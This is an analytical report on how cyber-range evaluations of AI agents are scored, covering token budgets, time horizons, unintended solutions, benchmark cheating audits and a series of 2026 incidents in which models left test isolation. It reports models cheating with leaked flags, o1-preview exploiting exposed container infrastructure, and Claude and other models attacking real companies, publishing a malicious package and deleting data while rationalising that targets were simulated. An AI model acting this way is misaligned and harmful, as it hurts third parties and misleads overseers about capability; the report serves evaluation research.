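McFadyen and colleagues used a stricter rule in their analysis of collections of tasks, counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. They excluded The Last Ones from that analysis because it is a single task. Under the same rule, Kimi K3's one completion would not count.

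### How the token budget changes the result

GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, so a comparison that includes it has to use that budget. This puts newer models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million.

In its April chart, AISI used 15 attempts for Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million, so a bend in the curve at 10 million may come from the smaller sample. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview had ten attempts throughout, which makes comparisons between those three more reliable.

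In a study of cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens is a little more than three doublings, so it adds about three times the gain from one doubling. If the pattern held, another gain of that size would require another tenfold increase in tokens.

A model may eventually stop improving as its budget grows, but this is hard to establish from a small sample. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. By that standard, two of the five models they examined on The Last Ones had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 did so at a low level, and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint did so at a high average that was still below the maximum.

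Each model had only five attempts, however. If one of the five had gained a single step between 50 and 100 million tokens, the average would have risen by 0.6 percentage points. That corresponds to about two points per tenfold increase in tokens, enough for the curve to count as rising. In its May post, AISI expected that recent models would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens, and the sample is too small to rule that out.

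Evaluators also decide what to tell the model during an attempt. In the tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, models learned whether they had completed the range but got no information about partial progress, so a model that submitted a wrong answer knew to continue. The researchers compared attempts with and without this kind of feedback on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and the feedback clearly raised the success rate on two. Two evaluators with the same range and token budget could therefore get different scores if only one gives feedback.

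### Why estimated human times are weak yardsticks

AISI's paper gives the human time for The Last Ones as 14 hours, while its later posts give 20. The April post cites the paper for a description of the range but doesn't explain the different figure. Both figures are estimates, so AISI probably revised the first one. The change makes the same completion look equivalent to 43% more human work.

AISI has better evidence for the human times in its narrow suite, a large collection of self-contained tasks that each test particular skills. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. But it had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

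Human speed can also change, so a time from one contest may be a poor guide to what people can do two years later. In Hack The Box's contests, the median solution came 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026. These times run from the start of the contest and don't measure how long a team spent on one challenge. The challenges, the participants, their preparation and their tools had all changed between the two contests, and Help Net Security notes that the data cannot separate these causes.

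Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. AISI says that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and have little trouble with others that people find hard. It still prefers human times to other measures of difficulty because it considers them more objective. Human times also give non-specialists a rough sense of scale, which a step count such as "step 17 of 32" does not.

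### Why AISI's doubling times do not apply to ranges

AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. It measures length by the time an expert would need for the task, and bases the estimate on the model's successes and failures across the narrow suite. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

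In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The earlier estimate implies nearly threefold growth in a year, and the later one nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

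Other estimates suggest a similar pace. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering results of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 in tests with ten security experts. The estimates use different methods and tasks, so the figures aren't interchangeable, but all three suggest a doubling within about half a year.

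Leaving out any single model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The bigger problem is that the narrow suite has become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, so the suite can't measure how long a task would have to be before these models started to fail. AISI says that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons.

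Ranges are longer, and many models still fail to complete them, but AISI had only two in May, so it left them out of its time-horizon calculation. To estimate a time horizon, evaluators need many tasks of different lengths, so that they can see where a model begins to fail. The Last Ones provides a result at only one length, which may be 14 or 20 hours. Ten attempts don't settle whether a model meets the 80% standard at that length: the later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 60% of its attempts, but the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

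Progress on narrow tasks also does not translate directly into progress on ranges. In July AISI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were both further behind the closed models on The Last Ones, a range, than on the narrow tasks. On the narrow tasks GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

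## When is a solution unintended, and should it count?

The scores above are based on the assumption that an agent with the right flag carried out the attack that the designers wanted to measure. Sometimes the agent got the flag another way, which the checking program can't detect. Evaluators who notice this in the transcript have to count the run as a success or a failure, or leave it out.

### Four unintended routes to the flag

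On the example network, an agent could get the flag in at least four ways that the designers did not have in mind:

| Kind of route | What could happen on the example network |
|---|---|
| Unplanned weakness inside the range | The file server's software has a flaw that the designers didn't know about. It gives the agent administrator rights without the password document. |
| Flaw in the machinery that runs the range | The program that starts and stops the virtual machines also obeys the agent, which uses it to open the research database. |
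| Ready-made answer | An earlier agent left a copy of the flag on the staff laptop, or somebody published a solution. |
| Attack outside the scope | The agent breaks into the evaluators' office network, where the designers keep the answer key. |

The four can overlap. For example, an agent that breaks into the office has both attacked an out-of-scope system and found a ready-made answer.

OpenAI (2024) reported in its o1 system card that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found to CTF challenges were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. OpenAI included these shortcuts in its completion rates. The distinction between intended and unintended solutions does not apply to a range without a planted attack path, such as Zero Energy, because the designers had no particular route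 in mind.

People can also be tempted to exploit flaws in the systems that host challenges. *NIZKCTF* (2017), a paper on making contest platforms more secure, describes a team in the finals of the 2016 CODEGATE contest that took control of a server hosting one of the challenges and found some "free flags" there. The team claims that it did not submit them until it had solved the challenges. OpenAI's o1-preview, by contrast, completed a broken challenge through the evaluation infrastructure.

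Some ready-made answers are easier to detect than others. If an agent opens a leftover file or searches for a published solution, the transcript shows it. But if the model remembers a solution from its training data, the transcript may show only that the agent quickly took the right steps.

An agent can attack systems outside the scope without escaping the test environment, because it can often reach systems that it has no permission to attack. In the incident that AISI reported in August 2026, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and models' actions reached GitHub, a public platform for software developers.

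Evaluators disagree about which of these routes are cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as a shortcut that leaves the scope or breaks an explicit rule. Under that definition, an agent that exploits an unplanned flaw in the file server has not cheated, because the file server is a permitted target. *Background*, part of a 2025 guide to cheating from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gives a broader definition. It counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

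AISI's definition is better for judging whether a model respects limits, while NIST's is better for judging a score, because a score can be misleading even if the model broke no rule.

### The argument over counting them

An attacker doesn't care which route the designers had in mind. Zhuo and colleagues point out that attackers are willing to fail repeatedly when attempts are cheap, because a few successes are enough to make a profit. On this view, every solution is evidence of ability, and a rule that rejects unexpected solutions could hide the most dangerous ones.

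The same argument applies to looking things up. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) notes that human players typically begin a challenge by searching the web for similar weaknesses and techniques, and that nobody considers this cheating. It draws the line at relying on a published solution to the challenge itself.

A test of a particular skill is invalid if the agent never used that skill. CAISI found examples in its version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit a specified vulnerability and cause a specified effect on a server. One task required the agent to make the server unresponsive. GPT-4o did so by overwhelming it with data, without exploiting the vulnerability. That might satisfy an attacker who only wanted the server offline, but CAISI wanted to know whether the model could exploit that particular vulnerability, and this result was no evidence that it could.

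NIST also objects that counting unintended solutions is unfair, because models that follow the intent of the instructions then score worse than equally skilled models that don't.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different claims. Exploiting the unplanned flaw in the file server should count in full as evidence that an agent can break into networks like the example, since real networks also contain unplanned flaws. But the same run provides no evidence about whether the agent can find a password among thousands of documents. Evaluators can credit the steps the agent carried out and mark the ones it bypassed as untested rather than failed.

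A flag obtained through the range's own machinery should not count towards either claim, because the company the range imitates doesn't have that machinery. The attack may still show a lot of skill, perhaps more than the planned route requires, and companies use virtual machines too. So evaluators can leave the run out of the completion rate but report it separately, both as a sign of ability and as a security problem of their own.

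For ready-made answers, CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the real setting the test imitates. A real attacker could read a public description of the flaw in the company's web server, but wouldn't find a contest player's published route to the company's research database. Leftover files are less clear-cut, because real employees also leave copies of sensitive data in the wrong place. Still, an earlier test run left the flag on the laptop, so evaluators can't infer from its discovery how often the agent would find real data that way.

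An attack outside the scope is still a real attack, and a criminal would not keep to the scope. However, the designers did not set the difficulty of the system that the agent attacked, so the success should not be counted as completing the range. It is also evidence about whether the model stays within the limits that its operator sets. If the evaluation is testing that, the run counts as a failure even though the agent returned the flag.

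Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by saying beforehand what they will accept. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that prompts state all the rules the evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt was too strict because it banned models from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. The new prompt permits the download, bans looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability, and warns that causing the effect by other means will count as a failure.

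### Twenty runs and four possible scores

Suppose evaluators run an agent 20 times on the example network. In four runs, a configuration error takes down the research database, so the intended solution is impossible. In two of these four, the agent still returns the flag, obtained through the machinery on the host (the physical server that runs the range). Everything works in the other 16 runs, and the agent gets the flag by attacking the range in five of them and by reading a leftover copy in one.

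| Calculation | Score | What the evaluators did | Claim that the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 20 | 40% | Counted every flag in every run | How often the agent returned the flag in this set-up, faults included |
| 6 / 16 | 37.5% | Left out the four broken runs and counted the leftover flag as a success | How often the agent returned the flag by any route when the range was working |
| 5 / 16 | 31% | Left out the four broken runs and counted the leftover flag as a failure | How often the agent demonstrably solved a working range |
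| 5 / 15 | 33% | Left out the four broken runs and the run with the leftover flag | How often the agent would solve a working range with no leftover flag, if the omitted run was typical |

Nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the range in the sixteenth working run without the leftover flag. The score for this batch would have been 6/16 if it had and 5/16 if it had not, and the estimate of 5/15 lies between these limits. That estimate is too high if the agent read the flag because it was stuck, and too low if it would probably have solved the range anyway.

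Which limit to use depends on what the evaluators want to establish. A laboratory that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should use the higher limit, because using the lower one means treating missing evidence as evidence of inability. A researcher who claims that the agent can carry out the attack should use the lower limit.

The four broken runs have to be left out together, because the decision to exclude a run should depend on the condition of the range, not on the result. An evaluator who removes the two failures because the target was down but keeps the two flags gets 8/18, or 44%. An evaluator who keeps all four runs but rejects every unintended solution gets 5/20, or 25%, which counts the database's failure to start against the agent.

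With only 16 runs, chance affects the score more than the choice of rule does. The 95% Wilson interval for 5/16 is 14% to 56%, which contains all the other scores. More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't settle which rule to use, just as they wouldn't correct for the router error on Zero Energy. Evaluators can let readers choose a rule by publishing the counts behind the score: five solves inside the range, one leftover flag, two flags from the machinery and four broken runs.

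### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release. METR was estimating the model's time horizon at 50% reliability (AISI uses 80%). It detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

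| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the scores in the invented example differ by only a few percentage points. Each disputed run changes a completion rate by a fixed amount, but a time horizon depends on the task length at which the model starts to fail. If the model cheats on the longest tasks and the evaluators count those runs as successes, they may find no length at which it clearly fails, and the estimate rises beyond what the suite can measure.

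Discarding the attempts, which seems like a fair compromise, left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than a year of continuous work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a different evaluator might have had fewer disputed runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

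### Leaked answers in public benchmarks

Audits of cyber benchmarks differ on how often agents find ready-made answers. CAISI searched its Cybench transcripts in 2025 and found four solves that relied on flags or solutions from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. That was 0.3% of the logs, which CAISI calls a lower bound. It also discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file they could open.

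*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate of cheating than an earlier audit it cites, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%). The researchers, from the security company dreadnode, ran 22 models once each on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. They gave the models web search and did not forbid using it to find solutions. The models passed 210 times, and 78 of these passes (37.1%) involved cheating.

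Part of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all attempts, including failed ones. Kouremetis and colleagues' figure would be 78 of 506, or about 15%, on the same basis. They also defined cheating more strictly. They counted a search for the challenge's name as cheating even if it turned up nothing useful, but allowed models to look up general techniques. Some earlier tests may also have included instructions that discouraged cheating.

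The paper concludes that cheating inflated scores up to fivefold. GPT-5.4, for instance, passed ten challenges but solved only two of them without cheating. However, this calculation assumes that a model couldn't have honestly solved the challenges it cheated on. The same study casts doubt on that, because when the researchers told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, GPT-5.4 solved nine without cheating.

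The usual ways of handling unintended solutions can produce very inaccurate scores. For example, without a rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 challenges, and 11 of those passes involved cheating. It also cheated on the four challenges it failed.

| Result for Claude Opus 4.8 | Challenges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, all passes count | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| No rule, cheating counts as failure | 8 of 23 | 35% |
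| No rule, attempts with cheating discarded | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Told to solve the challenges legitimately, clean solves only | 20 of 23 | 87% |
| Threatened with automatic failure for cheating, clean solves only | 14 of 23 | 61% |

In this case, the raw score was closer to what the model could do honestly than the score that counted cheating as failure. Across all the models, the pass rate without a rule averaged 41.5%, while the rate of clean solves averaged 26.1%. The polite instruction raised the rate of clean solves to 36.0%, so well over half of the apparent inflation may have come from challenges that the models could have solved cleanly but didn't. The averages are more reliable than the results for single models, which can differ by about four challenges from run to run, according to Kouremetis and colleagues.

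Lee and colleagues found leaks in another public collection, NYU CTF Bench. They gave an existing agent a web search tool, and its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The transcripts contained 71 cheating attempts. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which exposed the flags for every challenge.

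It is harder to establish whether a model saw a challenge's solution in training. Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in five live contests, whose challenges were too new for the models to have seen. The live challenges may also have been harder. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7% when the researchers told agents to use no pre-trained knowledge of the challenges and to rely only on their own reasoning. They attribute the drop to remembered solutions, but it could also have happened because agents read the instruction as a ban on general security knowledge.

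Most published scores don't come with an audit of this kind. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at reports from the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate cybersecurity, but none mentions checking those results for cheating. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in the results. Its scores on The Last Ones are therefore better protected from this error than a typical Cybench score, although AISI acknowledges that its checks may become less effective as models improve.

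### Broken tasks

Configuration errors can also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the two risks as false negatives, where nobody could have solved the task, and false positives, where an agent gets the flag through a weakness that isn't part of the challenge. For Cybench, they added an automatic check that each server was running, and they inspected every agent run by hand.

Older collections have more obvious faults. InterCode-CTF contains 100 high-school-level challenges, and several papers have had to exclude some of them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes ten. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excludes nine, of which seven depend on servers that no longer exist and two present information as images, which a text-only model can't read. *Cyber-Zero* used a copy in which somebody had restored another challenge's missing files, which probably explains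 why it excludes one fewer. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), from Palisade Research, also leaves out unsolvable tasks and notes that Google DeepMind had done the same.

In NYU CTF Bench, Lee and colleagues set aside four challenges they had used during development. Of the remaining 206 challenges, 26 (about one in eight) needed repair. Nine lacked files for building the software environment, seven had inconsistent local settings, five had incomplete materials, and five were in the wrong category.

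Such faults lower the maximum possible score and make published results hard to compare. An agent that solves 81 InterCode-CTF challenges scores 81% if the evaluators keep all 100, 89% if they remove nine broken ones and 90% if they remove ten. A reader who doesn't know which challenges they removed could mistake the difference for progress.

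## What do agents do when the intended target cannot be reached?

Suppose the research database in the example network is down, as it was in four of the 20 invented runs earlier. An agent completes the first four steps and finds nothing at the address where the flag should be. A human tester would probably call the organisers, but the agent can't. Its task is to get the flag by whatever method works, and it may have tens of millions of tokens left. Unless the designers planned for this case, the agent hasn't been told that it may stop. It may well keep looking, and what it does next depends on what else the evaluators have left within its reach.

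If the intended target cannot be reached and the evaluators have closed off everything else, the agent scores zero on a task that nobody could have completed, which is a false failure. If the agent can reach the software that runs the range, it may return the flag anyway, which is a false success. If it can reach the public internet, it may look for the flag in a real organisation's systems. The flag isn't there, so the checking program records another zero, and the score doesn't show that the agent has broken into the organisation's database. An agent that reports the fault and stops, as the evaluators would want, also scores zero.

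### A flag from a challenge that never started

In September 2024, OpenAI described an early case from its testing of a version of o1-preview without the public model's additional safety training. The model had to find and exploit a weakness in software running in a remote container, but a bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept the container from starting.

The model couldn't connect, suspected a network problem and scanned the network. It did not find the challenge, but it found a service for managing containers on the host, which a configuration error had left open. The model used this service to identify the broken container and briefly tried to work out why it had failed. When it couldn't repair the container, it started a new copy in a way that revealed the flag.

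This false success required two errors, a broken container and an exposed service. If the service had not been exposed, the model would have faced an impossible task and scored zero. Even with the service exposed, the model would probably have attacked the challenge as intended if the container had worked, since it started scanning only after it failed to connect.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. Its infrastructure did not rely on the boundary the model crossed, so the system as a whole remained secure. But OpenAI also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in the run. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. Here the model gathered more access when its goal proved impossible, and used that access to reach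 the goal in an unexpected way.

Both descriptions fit the facts, because the model did no damage but showed a pattern of behavior that could do damage elsewhere. "Power seeking" is a strong term for one transcript, though, since the model took the access it needed for the flag and OpenAI describes no other use of that access.

OpenAI also found that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at breaking a task into parts and revising a failed plan, and that such reasoning skills contributed to more "reward hacking". It used this term for cases where a model finds an easier way to accomplish a goal in a task that is underspecified, or that a bug should have made impossible. If reasoning skills do have this effect, evaluators should expect more capable models to exploit configuration errors more often, producing more false successes.

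In the December 2024 system card for the full o1 model, OpenAI reported that it had not observed this reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks. This is weak evidence that o1 was less inclined to do it, because OpenAI had also updated its evaluation methodology, and a model has no reason to look for another way in when every challenge starts properly.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents and, the same day, stopped all its cyber evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed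 the intrusions.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude actually had access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a January case that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

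The September account also corrects Anthropic's July statement that two of the three models had trouble reaching their simulated targets. One of the two, Opus 4.7, had attacked its target for most of the run but failed to get the flag.

| Model | What happened to the intended target | Where the agent went instead | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model made it unreachable by accident | An unrelated party's machine | The token budget ran out |
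| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It stayed up, but the model could not get the flag | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | The company's system stopped responding (in the run that Anthropic studied most closely) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was apparently working | A public software registry, then a security company | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | It shut down after 24 hours | A company on a neighbouring network address | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

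Only two of the four strictly involve a missing target. An agent that can't defeat its target seems to be in much the same position as one that can't find it, since both have run out of promising routes and still have budget left. Anthropic mentions no captured flag in any of the seven runs, so a program that checked only for the flag would have recorded all seven as ordinary failures.

The internal research model worked on its task as intended until the environment shut down the target, which Anthropic says was configured to run for only 24 hours. That limit is harmless when attempts are short, but the runs in these incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. While looking for its target, the model came across the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether this internet was real, ran tests, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned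 roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that some machines near its old target were the targets of other contestants. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a program to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop much sooner. It had given its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off, and it understood that the task had become impossible. It used a command for abandoning the task, but a configuration error in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. In the same run, it also found a way to the internet, got into a third party's machine, collected further login details, changed settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information.

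This is the clearest example of an agent that has no way to end its session, and Anthropic is less concerned about it than about the other three. Such an agent can still refrain from attacking anyone, however. The model raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of the passages where it reasoned about its next step.

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat app. After about 1,800 actions without success, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It wrote that this was a real website with real users. In two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and the system being real did not make it stop in any run. It obtained login details and several hundred rows of production data, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's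 account.

Mythos 5 found a document that told employees of a fictional company to install a Python package that did not exist. The model planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution. Publishing the package would have harmed nobody in a sealed range, but the model could reach PyPI, the registry from which most Python software is installed.

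The model spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to get the package published. PyPI required an email address, the email providers required a phone number, and the model looked for ways to get money to pay for one. PyPI removed the published package within the hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that check new packages. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

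Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. When security scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

### OpenAI, Meta, Google and Irregular's explanation

The same thing had happened with other laboratories' models. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident in tests where the models had also been told they had no internet access. A fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used login details for operating it. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still going on.

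The cases at Meta and Google are less well documented. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports Meta's statement that, during an evaluation in early July, an unreleased version of Muse Spark 1.1 used a security flaw to get into a website, where it viewed information and altered the database. Meta says its security staff went through over 10,000 logs of what the model had done. Google confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May.

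These accounts do not name the organisations, so it is unclear how many different ones the models attacked. Opus 4.7 found traces of earlier intruders in the real company's system, including a user name that referred to a CTF. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left these traces.

Irregular's explanation in August was that a fictional company name had happened to match a real domain, the environment could connect to the internet, and in a handful of cases models treated the real domain as part of the test. This fits the OpenAI and Opus 4.7 cases. It does not explain why Mythos 5 published a package or why the internal model attacked a neighbouring network address, since neither action depended on a shared name.

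On 3 November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct about the cause. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day. He also cited time pressure. Irregular says its evaluations typically involve thousands of simulations and take 48 to 72 hours.

Although the repair may have taken a day, the exposure lasted for months. Anthropic's first incident dates from January, Google's from May and Meta's from July. Either one error went unnoticed for about half a year, or similar errors kept happening. Time pressure could explain why somebody skipped a check before one evaluation, but it is a less convincing explanation for why neither Irregular nor its clients noticed agents on the public internet in their own transcripts for half a year.

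### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds the model in a test. An alignment failure would mean the model itself behaved in a way its developer did not want, regardless of faults in the set-up. Anthropic argued that the models had used an open connection rather than breaking out, had pursued no goals of their own, and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because the prompt was misleading.

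There is good evidence for the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Models from several companies did similar things, so one company's training can't be the whole explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate model failures. The security experts in Simmons (2026), *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also concluded that organisations need stronger operational controls.

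Small changes to the task also made a large difference. Anthropic tested this with replays, editing what a model had seen and restarting it from a chosen point in the transcript. In one replay, it told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. The model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope made it stop at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the figure was only 40%, so a warning at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 actions might do little.

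The evidence against Anthropic's July view is strongest for Mythos 5, and most of it comes from Anthropic. If the model had merely been misled, clear signs of the real internet should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic added such signs to replays just before the model committed to the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using the original route only when it was told explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

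Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only the original model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave it some reason to interpret ambiguous evidence differently. But that assurance became doubtful once the model could open real payment pages and email services.

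Mythos 5 should have given more weight to even a small chance that its target belonged to a real organisation. In a follow-up question early in the run, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that the target belonged to a real third party. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway. If an agent attacked 1,000 targets that it accurately judged to have a 5% chance of being real, it would attack about 50 real organisations.

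Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which was to assume that it had permission. It knew that the company was real, so the false statement about internet access does not excuse it. It said yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorised, but always conceded that it had no authorisation when Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system. In the replays, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model continued to interact with the company's system in 67% of cases with the evidence and 69% without it. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

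Models also differ when they face the same situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the package, it held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back in all of theirs. The comparison covers only one turn, and the other models were continuing a transcript they did not write. But the environment cannot explain the difference, because it was identical for all three. Kumari (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, that in a separate test AISI ran in July, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

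Anthropic has largely accepted this argument. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now sees two forms of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It still found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task.

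Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic had deliberately made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Anthropic chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and weak signs suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. Some of the model's other training tasks were impossible by accident, because of flaws in the simulated websites and programs. On those tasks, the model occasionally guessed passwords or invented data and justified this by saying that nothing was real. Anthropic found no single root cause, but these flawed tasks may have contributed to what happened in the broken test.

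Most of the damage required both kinds of failure, which is obscured by calling the incidents "closer to" one than the other. The open connection put real organisations within reach, and the models' behaviour determined whether they attacked them and how far they went. The connection is easier for an evaluator to control, because it can be checked and closed. An evaluator can't assume that an unreleased model will behave well, since learning how it behaves is often part of the reason for testing it. On the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, the software developer Willison (2026) called such tests "a spectacularly risky business" and said laboratories need to watch them closely. Anthropic's July verdict was therefore right about where containment had failed but too generous to the models.

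Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check all their judgements by hand. It has asked METR for an independent investigation. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, can be extended, and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, six METR employees received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

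### Are newer models better at stopping?

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. The internal research model, the most recent, realised that its target was real and stopped. In July Anthropic called this pattern consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

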